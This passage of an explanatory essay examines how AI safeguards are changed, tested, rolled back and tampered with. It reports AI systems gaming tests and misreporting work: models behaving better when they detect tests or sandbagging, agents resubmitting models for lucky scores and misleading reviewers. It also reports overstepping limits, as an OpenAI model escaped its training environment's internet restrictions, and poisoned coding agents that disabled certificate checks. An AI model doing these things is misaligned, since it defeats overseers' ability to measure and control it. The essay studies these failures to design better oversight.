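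Other evidence better fits the usual fear that models behave well because they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

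Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety testing, reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% figure can't tell whether to trust the model more or less than its scores suggest.

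For someone judging a safety modification, the trouble is that the old and new versions may differ in how often they notice a test. Suppose both refuse 99% of harmful requests when they recognise a test and 90% otherwise. The old version recognises 20% of the test requests and the new one 80%. Their measured refusal rates are then:

Old: 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 90% = 91.8%

New: 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% = 97.2%

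The new version appears 5.4 points better in testing, but in real use, where neither version suspects a test, both refuse 90%. A larger sample would only make the verifier more confident in an improvement that doesn't exist. This problem should affect filters less than models that reason about their situation, but it can affect most changes to trained refusals.

The verifier could run both versions twice, once with a line saying that this is a test. If the line changes the results a lot, the ordinary scores are less trustworthy. If it changes nothing, the model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have detected the test without the line. Real requests make a test more convincing, but OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can still reveal it.

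Anthropic admits that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also says in its 2026 Risk Report that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by building them from real internal transcripts, but doesn't intend to rely on realism alone. After a release, a company can also compare the test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

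### What the company tested and what it installed

Testing one configuration reveals little about another, and in a large system it is easy to install the wrong one. In 2025 Anthropic reported three faults that had made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that customers' interface to the model had not changed. The faults lowered the quality of answers and did not affect the safeguards, but a routing error could also send requests around a filter.

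A company may also install a good safeguard in too few places. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. Suppose tests correctly show that a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous behaviour in the jobs it covers, but it covers only 60% of jobs. If dangerous behaviour is equally common in all jobs, the company catches only 57% of it.

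### Installing a change in stages

Cisco, which sells filters for AI systems, avoids some of these problems by never overwriting a filter. Swanda and colleagues explain that nobody can edit an existing version and that each new version runs beside the old one, so staff can switch traffic back at once if something goes wrong. Simple rules that block a known pattern can go out quickly because their effects are predictable, whereas a retrained model takes days or weeks.

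The paper gives no figures on how many bad releases this procedure has caught. Cisco mainly worries that an update will suddenly block its customers' legitimate work. A company protecting people from severe harm could use the same procedure, but it should watch missed attacks at least as closely as false alarms.

Staff first confirm that the installed version of the biology filter is the approved one by comparing the hash of the installed files with the hash in the approval. They do the same for the threshold, the system prompt and the model behind the filter. The right file can still be in the wrong place, so they should also send a few hundred of the verifier's requests through the live system and check that the verdicts match. Numerical noise may change a handful of close decisions, but a larger difference means something is wrong. These checks are not enough to convince outsiders that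 the approved version is running.

Next, the new filter runs alongside the old one, but only the old filter's decisions take effect. In the earlier sample of 100 harmful category 10 requests, eight got past only the new filter and three got past only the old one. At that rate, in a week with 200 such requests, the new filter would miss about 16 that the old one catches and catch about 6 that the old one misses. If the filters were equally good, the new one would be wrong in at least 16 of 22 disagreements less than 3% of the time.

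Real requests aren't labeled, so someone has to read the cases on which the filters disagree. If the filters also disagree on 1% of 100,000 legitimate requests, a few people could read those additional 1,000 in a week. Reading the disagreements won't reveal harmful requests that both filters miss. Attackers also can't see the new filter's verdicts yet, so this step can't show how they will adapt.

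Comparing whole models by running the new one in the background is harder. A user's second message responds to the old model's first answer, so the new model soon has to continue a conversation that its own answers would not have led to. And if the new model is an agent, the company can't let it carry out its actions, because those actions might be what the company is worried about.

The company then releases the new filter to a small share of users, say 5%. Of the 200 harmful requests a week in category 10, about ten would reach the new filter. At the miss rates in the invented example, one extra request would get through every two weeks, instead of ten a week with a full release. But ten requests a week are far too few to measure a miss rate. The small release is better at revealing what the silent run couldn't, including new attacks, complaints from clinicians, and strange effects on the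 monitoring team's alerts.

During this stage, staff watch measures that the decider set beforehand, each with a limit at which the system automatically restores the old filter. One useful measure is how many test requests the live filter misses. For example, the company could send it 100 requests from category 10 each day, drawn at random from a large secret collection, and reverse the release if the filter misses ten or more in a day.

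| True miss rate | Chance of reversal on any day | Chance over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, as approved | 0.7% | 9% in two weeks |
| 9%, after a fault in installation | 41% | 98% in one week |

A 9% chance of an unnecessary reversal is tolerable if going back is easy. The company could lower that chance by raising the limit, but a bad filter would then stay in use for longer. The company also needs to add recent attacks to the collection regularly, or the filter could keep passing while attackers find new ways through.

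The limit has to be automatic because people who have worked on a filter for months will find reasons to wait another day. OpenAI's staff needed a weekend to conclude that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong, even with hundreds of millions of users to learn from.

### Who may reverse a change, and who may reinstate it

Anyone on duty should be able to reverse a release without asking the person who proposed it, and so should the monitoring system. Some reversals will be unnecessary. The company should count these and adjust the limits if there are too many, but it shouldn't punish people who acted in good faith, because that would make others hesitate.

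Reversing a change can be risky, because restoring the old filter reopens any dangerous hole the new one closed. The proposal should therefore specify a fallback in advance. For the biology filter, the company could run both versions and block whatever either one flags, or stop the system from answering biology questions.

Reinstating the change should be harder than reversing it, because the proposer will tend to see each reversal as a false alarm. Only the decider should be able to reinstate it, after someone has found the cause of the problem and the verifier has tested the repair on new requests.

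How OpenAI decides whether to resume paused work depends on what was paused. Its monitor for long-running models can pause a session and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. This is convenient when the monitor interrupts ordinary programming, but the user wants the work finished, so for serious alerts someone else should confirm that the alarm was false. OpenAI was stricter after the Hugging Face break-in, when it paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code and judged each job individually before letting it resume.

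### OpenAI's Control Room

People who have the authority to stop an AI system need to know when to do so. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models got past the internet restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a person acknowledged it roughly three minutes after that. The training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped.

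OpenAI already had a 30-minute limit for either dismissing a serious alert or pausing the activity. If the September alert counted as serious, stopping the activity took five times as long as the limit allowed. The monitor worked, and the person reading its alerts did their job. The failure occurred between the alert and the stop, a step that a test of the monitor alone would not have covered.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. The job loses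 that permission once a researcher or a monitor orders a stop.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests, and OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. The job's own program may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. Enforcing the stop in the software that runs the models is sensible because that software is more uniform and changes less than research teams' own programs, some of which will have faults.

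If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request until the service is back. Otherwise, an attacker or a misbehaving agent could remove the safeguard by crashing it. But this means one broken service can halt all of the company's research, and impatient staff may look for a way around Control Room. OpenAI continuously checks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider.

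The same rule would suit a biology filter. If the filter stops responding, the model should stop answering biology questions, even though some clinicians will have to wait. Control Room doesn't cover public products, which OpenAI says have their own systems for taking a model offline.

The 35 seconds are counted from when Control Room receives the order. In September, most of the delay came before anyone gave an order. Control Room would have shortened that delay only if the monitor had sent the order itself, or if the staff had known they were supposed to send it. It also can't undo what an agent has already done, and it does nothing about behaviour that no monitor detects.

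CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. OpenAI could address some of these doubts with regular unannounced drills, in which someone triggers a fake alert and measures the time from the alert to the last output.

Control Room could also help with ordinary safeguard changes. Before giving permission, it could check that the job is using the approved version of each filter and monitor. A developer would then discover a wrong installation at the first request.

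### When a supplier changes the model

Many companies build products on a model that someone else runs. The supplier can retrain the model, alter its safety policies or move it to different servers without changing the name or address that customers use for it. A clinic's software might then refuse questions about poisons that it answered the day before, or a school's carefully tested AI tutor might answer questions it used to decline.

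Chishti and colleagues propose that customers treat such an update like any other change to software they depend on. The customer first writes a "production contract", a set of measurable rules for how the model must behave in its product. The supplier doesn't sign it. The clinic's contract might require the model to answer 98% of its questions about poisons correctly and never give instructions for making a poison. The customer then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, runs each test several times because the model's answers vary, and compares each group's results with a threshold set for that group. If any group fails, a release gate blocks the update until someone reviews it.

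The researchers tried the method on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times. Login and database code stayed fairly stable, but output in strict data formats varied much more between models. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4, then failed one the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the supplier, though with so few runs it could easily have been chance. They acknowledge that they wrote the prompts by hand, chose the thresholds by intuition, and don't yet know how many runs are enough.

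A release gate also works only if the customer can stay on the old version until the new one passes its tests, so the supplier has to keep the old version available under a fixed name. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the customer can only test the new version once it is already in use. It can rerun its tests every day, but if they fail, it needs a fallback, such as another supplier's model or a human expert, or it must switch the feature off.

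So customers also need promises from the supplier in an ordinary contract. A hospital could ask for fixed version names, 30 days' notice before a change that alters what the system refuses, and access to the previous version for 90 days. Large customers may get such terms, but small firms probably won't unless suppliers offer them to everyone.

When a supplier has just found a serious hole, requiring notice before the fix would give attackers 30 days to use it and let customers stay on the faulty version for another 90. The contract should waive notice in such cases, but only for changes that add restrictions, as with emergency changes inside a developer. A customer needs warning before the supplier loosens a safeguard, because it may have relied on that safeguard when deciding whom to let use the product.

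## Guarding against deliberate weakening by people and by AI systems

Staged releases and automatic reversals catch some bad changes, whether accidental or deliberate, but a person who wants a safeguard to fail will try to evade these checks. That person could be a spy or a resentful employee, or perhaps more often a manager who thinks the rules are silly and the launch can't wait. AI systems now propose changes too, and nobody can assume that their proposals are sound.

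### What a dishonest proposer can falsify

To get a harmful change installed, a proposer has to mislead or bypass the people who judge it. The deception can be in the change itself, its description, the measure used to evaluate it, or the approval process.

| What is false | Example with the biology filter | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change | A retrained filter with a deliberate hidden weakness | A loss that the stated purpose doesn't explain, often in one narrow group of requests | The verifier chooses the test requests, and someone else reviews the training data and rebuilds the filter |
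| The description | A "repair for clinicians" that also lets through laboratory methods | Decisions change outside the declared scope | The proposer files the scope before the work, and the verifier measures what changed |
| The yardstick | A new test set on which almost any filter does well | The old filter's score also improves on the new test | Changes to tests need prior approval, and both filters take both tests |
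| The process | An edit to the live system that nobody reviewed | The running version matches no approval | The release software installs only approved versions |

A misleading measure of improvement is fairly easy to expose. Suppose a proposer reports that a new filter misses 3% of harmful requests, down from 4%, and mentions in passing that the team has updated the test set. The verifier runs the old and new filters on both the old and new test sets.

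| Harmful requests missed | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 4% | 2% |
| New filter | 6% | 3% |

The reported improvement comes from comparing the old filter on the old test with the new filter on the new test. On either test alone, the new filter misses 50% more requests than the old one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take part in their own improvement, recommends this kind of same-test comparison to separate changes in the system from changes in how it is scored. The team may still have had a good reason to replace the test.

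A false description of a change is hard to spot by reading it, since the same words can describe a change that loosens a safeguard and one that repairs it. The verifier can write a short summary of what changed before reading the proposer's version, then compare the two. Large differences need an explanation, though it may be innocent.

Hidden weaknesses are the hardest problem, because a test finds only those that its requests trigger. If a filter has a weakness that affects one harmful request in a million, a random sample of 600 has about a 0.06% chance of including such a request. More safety training may not remove the weakness. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model survived later safety training.

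The company therefore has to control how the filter is made as well as test the result. A second team can retrain the filter from the recorded data and code. If the two copies disagree more often than training noise would explain, someone may have altered the original after training. But retraining will reproduce any weakness that came from the data, so someone other than the proposer has to review the data too. The company can afford to retrain a small classifier but not a frontier model, so for a frontier model it has to rely more on restricting and recording access to the training process.

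### The unauthorised changes to Grok

The clearest public examples of someone bypassing the approval process come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which said twice in 2025 that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. The edits added political instructions and did not concern weapons or hacking, but a person who can add an instruction to the live prompt can probably also delete a safety instruction.

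In February, users of Musk's social network, X, noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because xAI left the prompt open to users. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said on X that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk wasn't involved.

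xAI removed the line once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". He was right that openness had helped. But one employee had been able to change what Grok told the public, and the company seems to have relied on its customers to notice.

The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its answers on unrelated subjects, including business software. This time users noticed the answers rather than the instruction. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, two computer scientists suspected that the system prompt had been edited, because that is a very fast way to change a chatbot's output if you don't care about side effects.

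xAI confirmed the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It had reversed the change by then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement, which says that someone had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. The statement doesn't identify the person or explain how they did it.

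The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The next serious failure came within two months. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Late on 7 July, the company also updated some of the code that feeds into the bot. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, and xAI paused its chatbot's replies on the evening of 8 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed the code update in its apology and said it had removed the faulty code.

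xAI has largely kept its promise to publish the prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that the company was regularly releasing their full text, while Google DeepMind and Meta released nothing comparable for their leading models. xAI still had the collection open to the public in autumn 2026. It was useful in July 2025, when Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, could read the repairs line by line.

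However, the public record was incomplete. xAI's account of the July failure quoted a prompt instruction telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text had never appeared in the published history. He pointed out that xAI was updating the collection by hand, and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. A stronger safeguard would be for the live system to load its prompt only from the approved, published copy, so that an unauthorised edit made anywhere else would have no effect.

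The other two promises are harder to assess. If the monitoring team was in place by July, it took most of a day to stop the posts. It is also hard to tell from the July failure whether xAI tightened its reviews, because the company itself had made the changes. A review step stops an employee from acting alone, but it doesn't help much if the reviewers approve a risky instruction without first testing it on a few hundred ordinary questions.

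### Why intent is hard to prove

According to xAI, the employee who made the February change was trying to help. VentureBeat considers whether the May change was a political stunt, the work of a disgruntled employee or a bad experiment, and finds no evidence to choose between them. Even a company that has all the logs can't determine a person's motive from what they typed.

The evidence is even weaker for trained filters, because serious flaws often arise in them by accident. For example, the new biology filter's weakness in category 10 would look the same in test results whether someone deliberately removed the relevant training examples or the team had few to begin with. In the second case, the filter would have learned to ignore those few examples while learning to trust clinicians.

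Deliberate sabotage is also presumably rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is sabotage and always causes a loss concentrated in one category, while 5% of honest proposals cause such a loss by accident. About 51 of the 1,000 proposals will then cause such a loss, and 50 of those will be honest. A company that treated the loss as proof of sabotage would be wrong 98% of the time.

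The decider doesn't need to know whether a loss was deliberate. A five-point loss in category 10 exceeds the tolerance either way, so the old filter stays. Judging the effect also lets the company reject the work without accusing the person who did it.

Separating the proposer from the decider works for the same reason. If Grok's release software had required a second person's approval, the well-meaning employee in February would have had to explain the idea to a colleague, who would probably have objected. A saboteur would have had to deceive or recruit that colleague, and either is riskier than acting alone. The protection is weaker if both people rely on the same misleading report, as in the calculation for two reviewers, so the decider still needs the verifier's own tests.

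Separation also fails if one person can give orders to both sides or get around the software. The rule has to apply to the chief executive and to the few engineers who maintain the release system. Those engineers could remove the approval step itself, so a change to the release software should require approval from someone who can't edit it.

Intent matters once the company has rejected the change. If someone may have acted in bad faith, the company should recheck that person's earlier work and perhaps suspend their access. Evidence of intent might include messages, access records, or a false statement about which data they used. A separate group should investigate, and the decision about the filter shouldn't wait for its findings.

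### What the controls cost

A second approval slows down repairs, but for most safeguards a short wait does little harm. If 18 harmful category 10 requests get past the biology filter each week, waiting two hours for a second person to approve a better filter lets through about 0.2 more. Staff can also add a temporary block at once under the emergency rule. Repairs that loosen a filter take longer, and the delay mainly affects legitimate users, who may wait a week for an answer the old filter should not have blocked.

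Honest staff may also feel that the company suspects them, with some reason, since on the figures above nearly everyone whose work raises an alarm is innocent. The company can reduce the insult by applying the same checks to everyone's changes and by telling proposers what raised the alarm so that they can respond. Special checks for foreign or recently hired employees would be unfair and would miss a trusted insider. Blaming the February edit on a newcomer from a rival firm, as Babuschkin did, draws attention away from the missing approval step.

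Perhaps the most serious problem is that reviewers get used to saying yes. Someone who has approved 200 good changes in a row will probably read the next one less carefully and may come to see approval as a formality, even though the log will still show two signatures on every change.

One remedy is to plant a few harmful changes among the real ones, much as airport security staff send fake weapons through the scanners. If a company plants ten a year, a reviewer who approves 30% of harmful changes has only about a 3% chance of catching all ten (0.7¹⁰). The planted changes give the company a rough measure of its reviewers' error rate, which it otherwise has no good way to learn. Reviewers should know about the practice, and the release software must block every planted change even if a reviewer approves it.

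The company should also keep the proposals it rejects, because a pattern of choosing the riskier option might mean that reviewers give too much weight to usefulness, even if no single approval looks suspicious. Gong and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted candidates, whose rates of harmful actions are 10% and 30%. The average is 20%, so always picking the riskier one raises the rate by 10 points.

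### When AI systems propose the safeguards

In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether AI agents can repair other models' behaviour (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They chose ten problems that already have public tests, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and invented facts. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. It then used the score to plan its next attempt.

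The score was a geometric mean across three to five tests of the same problem, so it fell to zero if any test showed no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't make up for ignoring one kind of jailbreak by doing very well on another. A decider could rank candidate filters the same way, but would still need a tolerance for each category.

The study separated proposing from approving more strictly than many companies do. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper without results, which the system then froze. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model or using test data. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Any edit to the approved code required a new approval. A separate program scored only trained models whose methods had been approved. The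 operating system also blocked the agents from accessing one test of each problem.

On all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better in nearly all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

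Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and never saw a result, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

Another experiment more closely resembled a real safety modification. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

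After the runs, a monitor found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model because noise might give it a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a test, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some cases fell into more than one group). None of the 39 cases produced a method that the researchers reported, and only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

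These agents wrote down what they were trying to do, which gave the researchers better evidence of intent than a company usually gets from its employees, but that advantage could disappear. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found. The monitor that approved the code and the agents that wrote it ran on the same model, so they may well have shared some blind spots.

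The study also provides little evidence about side effects. The researchers disqualified a method only if the trained model's whole confidence interval on a general ability test fell below the original's. A real loss can easily pass this form of the no-detected-harm rule. The main experiments addressed one problem at a time, although the researchers acknowledge that fixing one can worsen another. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks. The results support letting AI systems propose repairs for problems that people can already measure, but they don't show that the same systems could judge those repairs or find a problem for which nobody has written a test.

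### An instruction that later versions inherited

An AI system can also weaken a safeguard because somebody has tampered with what it learns from. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studies coding agents that rewrite their own instructions or tools after taking a set of programming tests. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed that a corrupted compiler (the program that turns source code into software) could pass its corruption on to every later version of itself.

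Roesner and Kohno wrote programming tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off certificate checking, which confirms that a program has reached the real website. Skipping the check can be reasonable on a private test server, but on the public internet it lets an attacker intercept the traffic. They gave these tasks to Hyperagents, a research system in which one agent edits another's instructions, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model.

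In both runs, the system added an instruction to skip the check within three rounds of self-improvement. The researchers then gave the resulting agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, on websites with valid certificates. All 30 solutions in each run were insecure. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary certificates in the tests, none of the solutions in either run were insecure. The poisoned agents also skipped the check when fetching a page was only a small part of a larger job. They still completed the job correctly, so a customer who tested only whether the program worked would not have noticed the problem.

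Removing the bad tests didn't help. Roesner and Kohno took one poisoned agent through five more rounds of improvement.

| Tests used in the five extra rounds | Insecure solutions afterwards |
|---|---|
| The same tasks with ordinary certificates | 30 of 30 |
| General security tests, plus one on certificates | 30 of 30 |
| Tests written to penalise this exact flaw | 0 of 30 |

Only the tests that targeted the flaw made the system delete the instruction, and someone has to know about a flaw before they can write such tests. The original agent had written secure code every time, so restoring it would have been a much more reliable fix, if the company had kept a copy.

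Another system in the study, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), has three AI reviewers examine every proposed change, and they approved the harmful instruction. When SICA ran on an open model called Qwen3.5, all three explicitly endorsed the instruction as a way to pass the tests, and their objections were about complexity and testing. When SICA ran on Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording and the instruction remained.

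Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto security problems. In the first round, it accepted the argument that the agent needed the change to pass its tests, and half of the solutions to ordinary tasks were insecure. In the next round it objected, after which every solution was secure. A specialist reviewer seems to help, but this was one small experiment.

The attack doesn't always work. A third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, normally has an instruction for its agent to improve general skills and not to tailor itself to particular tests. The researchers could poison it only after rewriting that instruction, which an outside attacker couldn't have done. They also used test sets containing only bad tasks, and don't know whether a few bad tasks among many good ones would have the same effect. All three are research systems, and the flaw was in the code these systems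 wrote for others. It is an inference, though a reasonable one, that an agent improving a biology filter could learn a similar bad habit from a poisoned test set.

### Keeping approval outside what the system can edit

The two 2026 surveys of self-improving AI draw broadly the same conclusion from this kind of evidence. Gong and colleagues recommend separating the power to approve lasting changes from the ability to propose them. They say that if a change affects the evaluator or the update procedure, approval must stay with an authority that the change "cannot itself modify or replace". *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that a system that can revise its own evaluation criteria can raise its score by changing what is measured, and that a system that can modify the auditing or rollback procedures can weaken oversight of everything that follows.

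An agent working on the biology filter could therefore write new training data, train candidates and explain which one it prefers. It shouldn't be able to edit the verifier's tests, the tolerances, the approval records or its own permissions. It also shouldn't be able to delete the old filter or alter the monitoring that would trigger a return to it.

The company has to enforce these limits outside the agent, because an instruction to leave something alone may not be enough. In early runs of the Hyperagents experiment, Sonnet 4.5 recovered hidden tests and model answers that the system's designers had accidentally left within its reach. The company should also keep the records of which other systems depend on a filter out of the agent's reach, because it needs those records to undo a bad change.

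Separate approval can fail when an attacker supplies the tests. In the poisoning experiment, the agents got good scores on the attacker's tests without needing to tamper with their judge. An independent human decider who looked only at those scores would have approved the same harmful instruction. The decider needs tests from another source, including some for properties that the proposer wasn't trying to improve.

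| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Later versions can inherit a harmful instruction | Tested by Roesner and Kohno on three research systems, one of which they had to modify |
| AI reviewers can approve such an instruction | Tested on one of those systems |
| Separate approval and scoring can keep most cheating out of the results | Consistent with Chen and colleagues, who didn't compare it with a run lacking those controls |
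| The same separation would stop a capable system that is trying to defeat it | Inferred |

There is still little evidence for the surveys' principles, but the rule's drawbacks are small compared with the damage it might prevent. An agent can find a better filter without permission to edit its own tests.

### When the model disagrees with a correction

A safety modification can also change the AI system that is doing the work, and that system may object. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude may express disagreement with a correction through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in work it finds wrong. It should not use lies, sabotage or attempts to escape to resist being corrected, retrained or shut down. If the people who instruct Claude disagree about safety,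 Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes.

Anthropic justifies this rule by arguing that current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude, and that people can't yet verify whether an AI system's values and judgment are good enough to trust it with such decisions. It doesn't base the rule on being wiser than the model. The company admits a drawback, which is that Claude should accept a correction even if Claude is right and Anthropic is wrong. It accepts this drawback because a model with subtly bad values might be just as confident that it was right.

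The reference to official processes also covers rogue employees. If Claude has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not deceive or sabotage anyone. In practice, a model would often struggle to tell what is authorised. An unauthorised line in a system prompt looks exactly like an authorised one, and Grok followed both of the instructions that xAI later disowned.

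Under the constitution, Claude should shape other models in AI development work only as its instructions and the intentions behind them allow, and should not aim to preserve its own traits. This is sensible for an agent that proposes safeguards. But Anthropic instils this behavior through training, and a later safety modification could weaken it, so the company still needs permissions that apply even when the training fails.

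People can have the final say and still consider the model's objections. In the SICA experiment, the agent's warning about its own instruction was correct, but the reviewers did not pursue it. A company should record any objection an AI system raises to a safety modification, send it to the decider with the verifier's results, and require a written answer from a person before the change goes in.

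## Making the verdict credible to outsiders

Suppose a company announces that its new biology filter has passed every test. To judge this claim, a customer, journalist or regulator needs to know what changed, who tested it, whether that tester could have found and published a failure, and whether the version that passed is the one now running. Companies often answer some of these questions, but usually in a form that outsiders can't check.

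### What companies leave out

Zhu's September 2026 study measured how well developers explain changes to their safety frameworks. It covers 710 commitments from twelve pairs of consecutive versions, published by seven of the twelve developers that have a framework. The study classed a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. For example, a change from "we will" to "we may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't.

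Zhu then looked for each material change in the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but leaves out the direction or the substance. If the account doesn't mention even the group, the change is silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify, and it has a strict and a lenient form:

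strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / material changes

lenient rate = silent / material changes

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* made 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share of unannounced changes is 57% (24/42) if partly announced changes count as unannounced, and 24% (10/42) if they don't.

OpenAI's published list of twelve changes left out a new footnote, under which models distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures. It also left out that OpenAI had weakened its promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and would now provide that access at its own discretion.

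The overall rates of 64% (strict) and 30% (lenient) are based on 392 material changes in the eight revisions that had some account of what had changed. The other four revisions were all from xAI, which published no account of any of them. The 75% share of weakenings is based on 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, and it includes commitments that developers moved out of the framework.

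By the strict standard, developers were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures are 33% and 30%, too close to tell apart. So developers usually mentioned the general area of a weakening, but often didn't tell readers whether the change was a weakening or a strengthening. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. In the next version, it removed the number and the dates, and it announced that it had sharpened its definitions.

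The study's biggest weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis. Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Anthropic makes Claude, and its framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing suggests that the models favoured Anthropic, but a second human coder would have removed the doubt.

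The exact percentages are also fairly uncertain. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether the company had announced the change fully or only partly. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments gives 49% and 20%. The share of weakenings varies less, staying between 67% and 78% whichever developer one leaves out. These results don't show that anyone meant to hide anything, and Zhu doesn't claim they do.

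### A reason is easier to write than a list

Two sets of rules already oblige developers to explain revisions to their frameworks. Zhu summarises both and proposes something stricter.

| | What the developer must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
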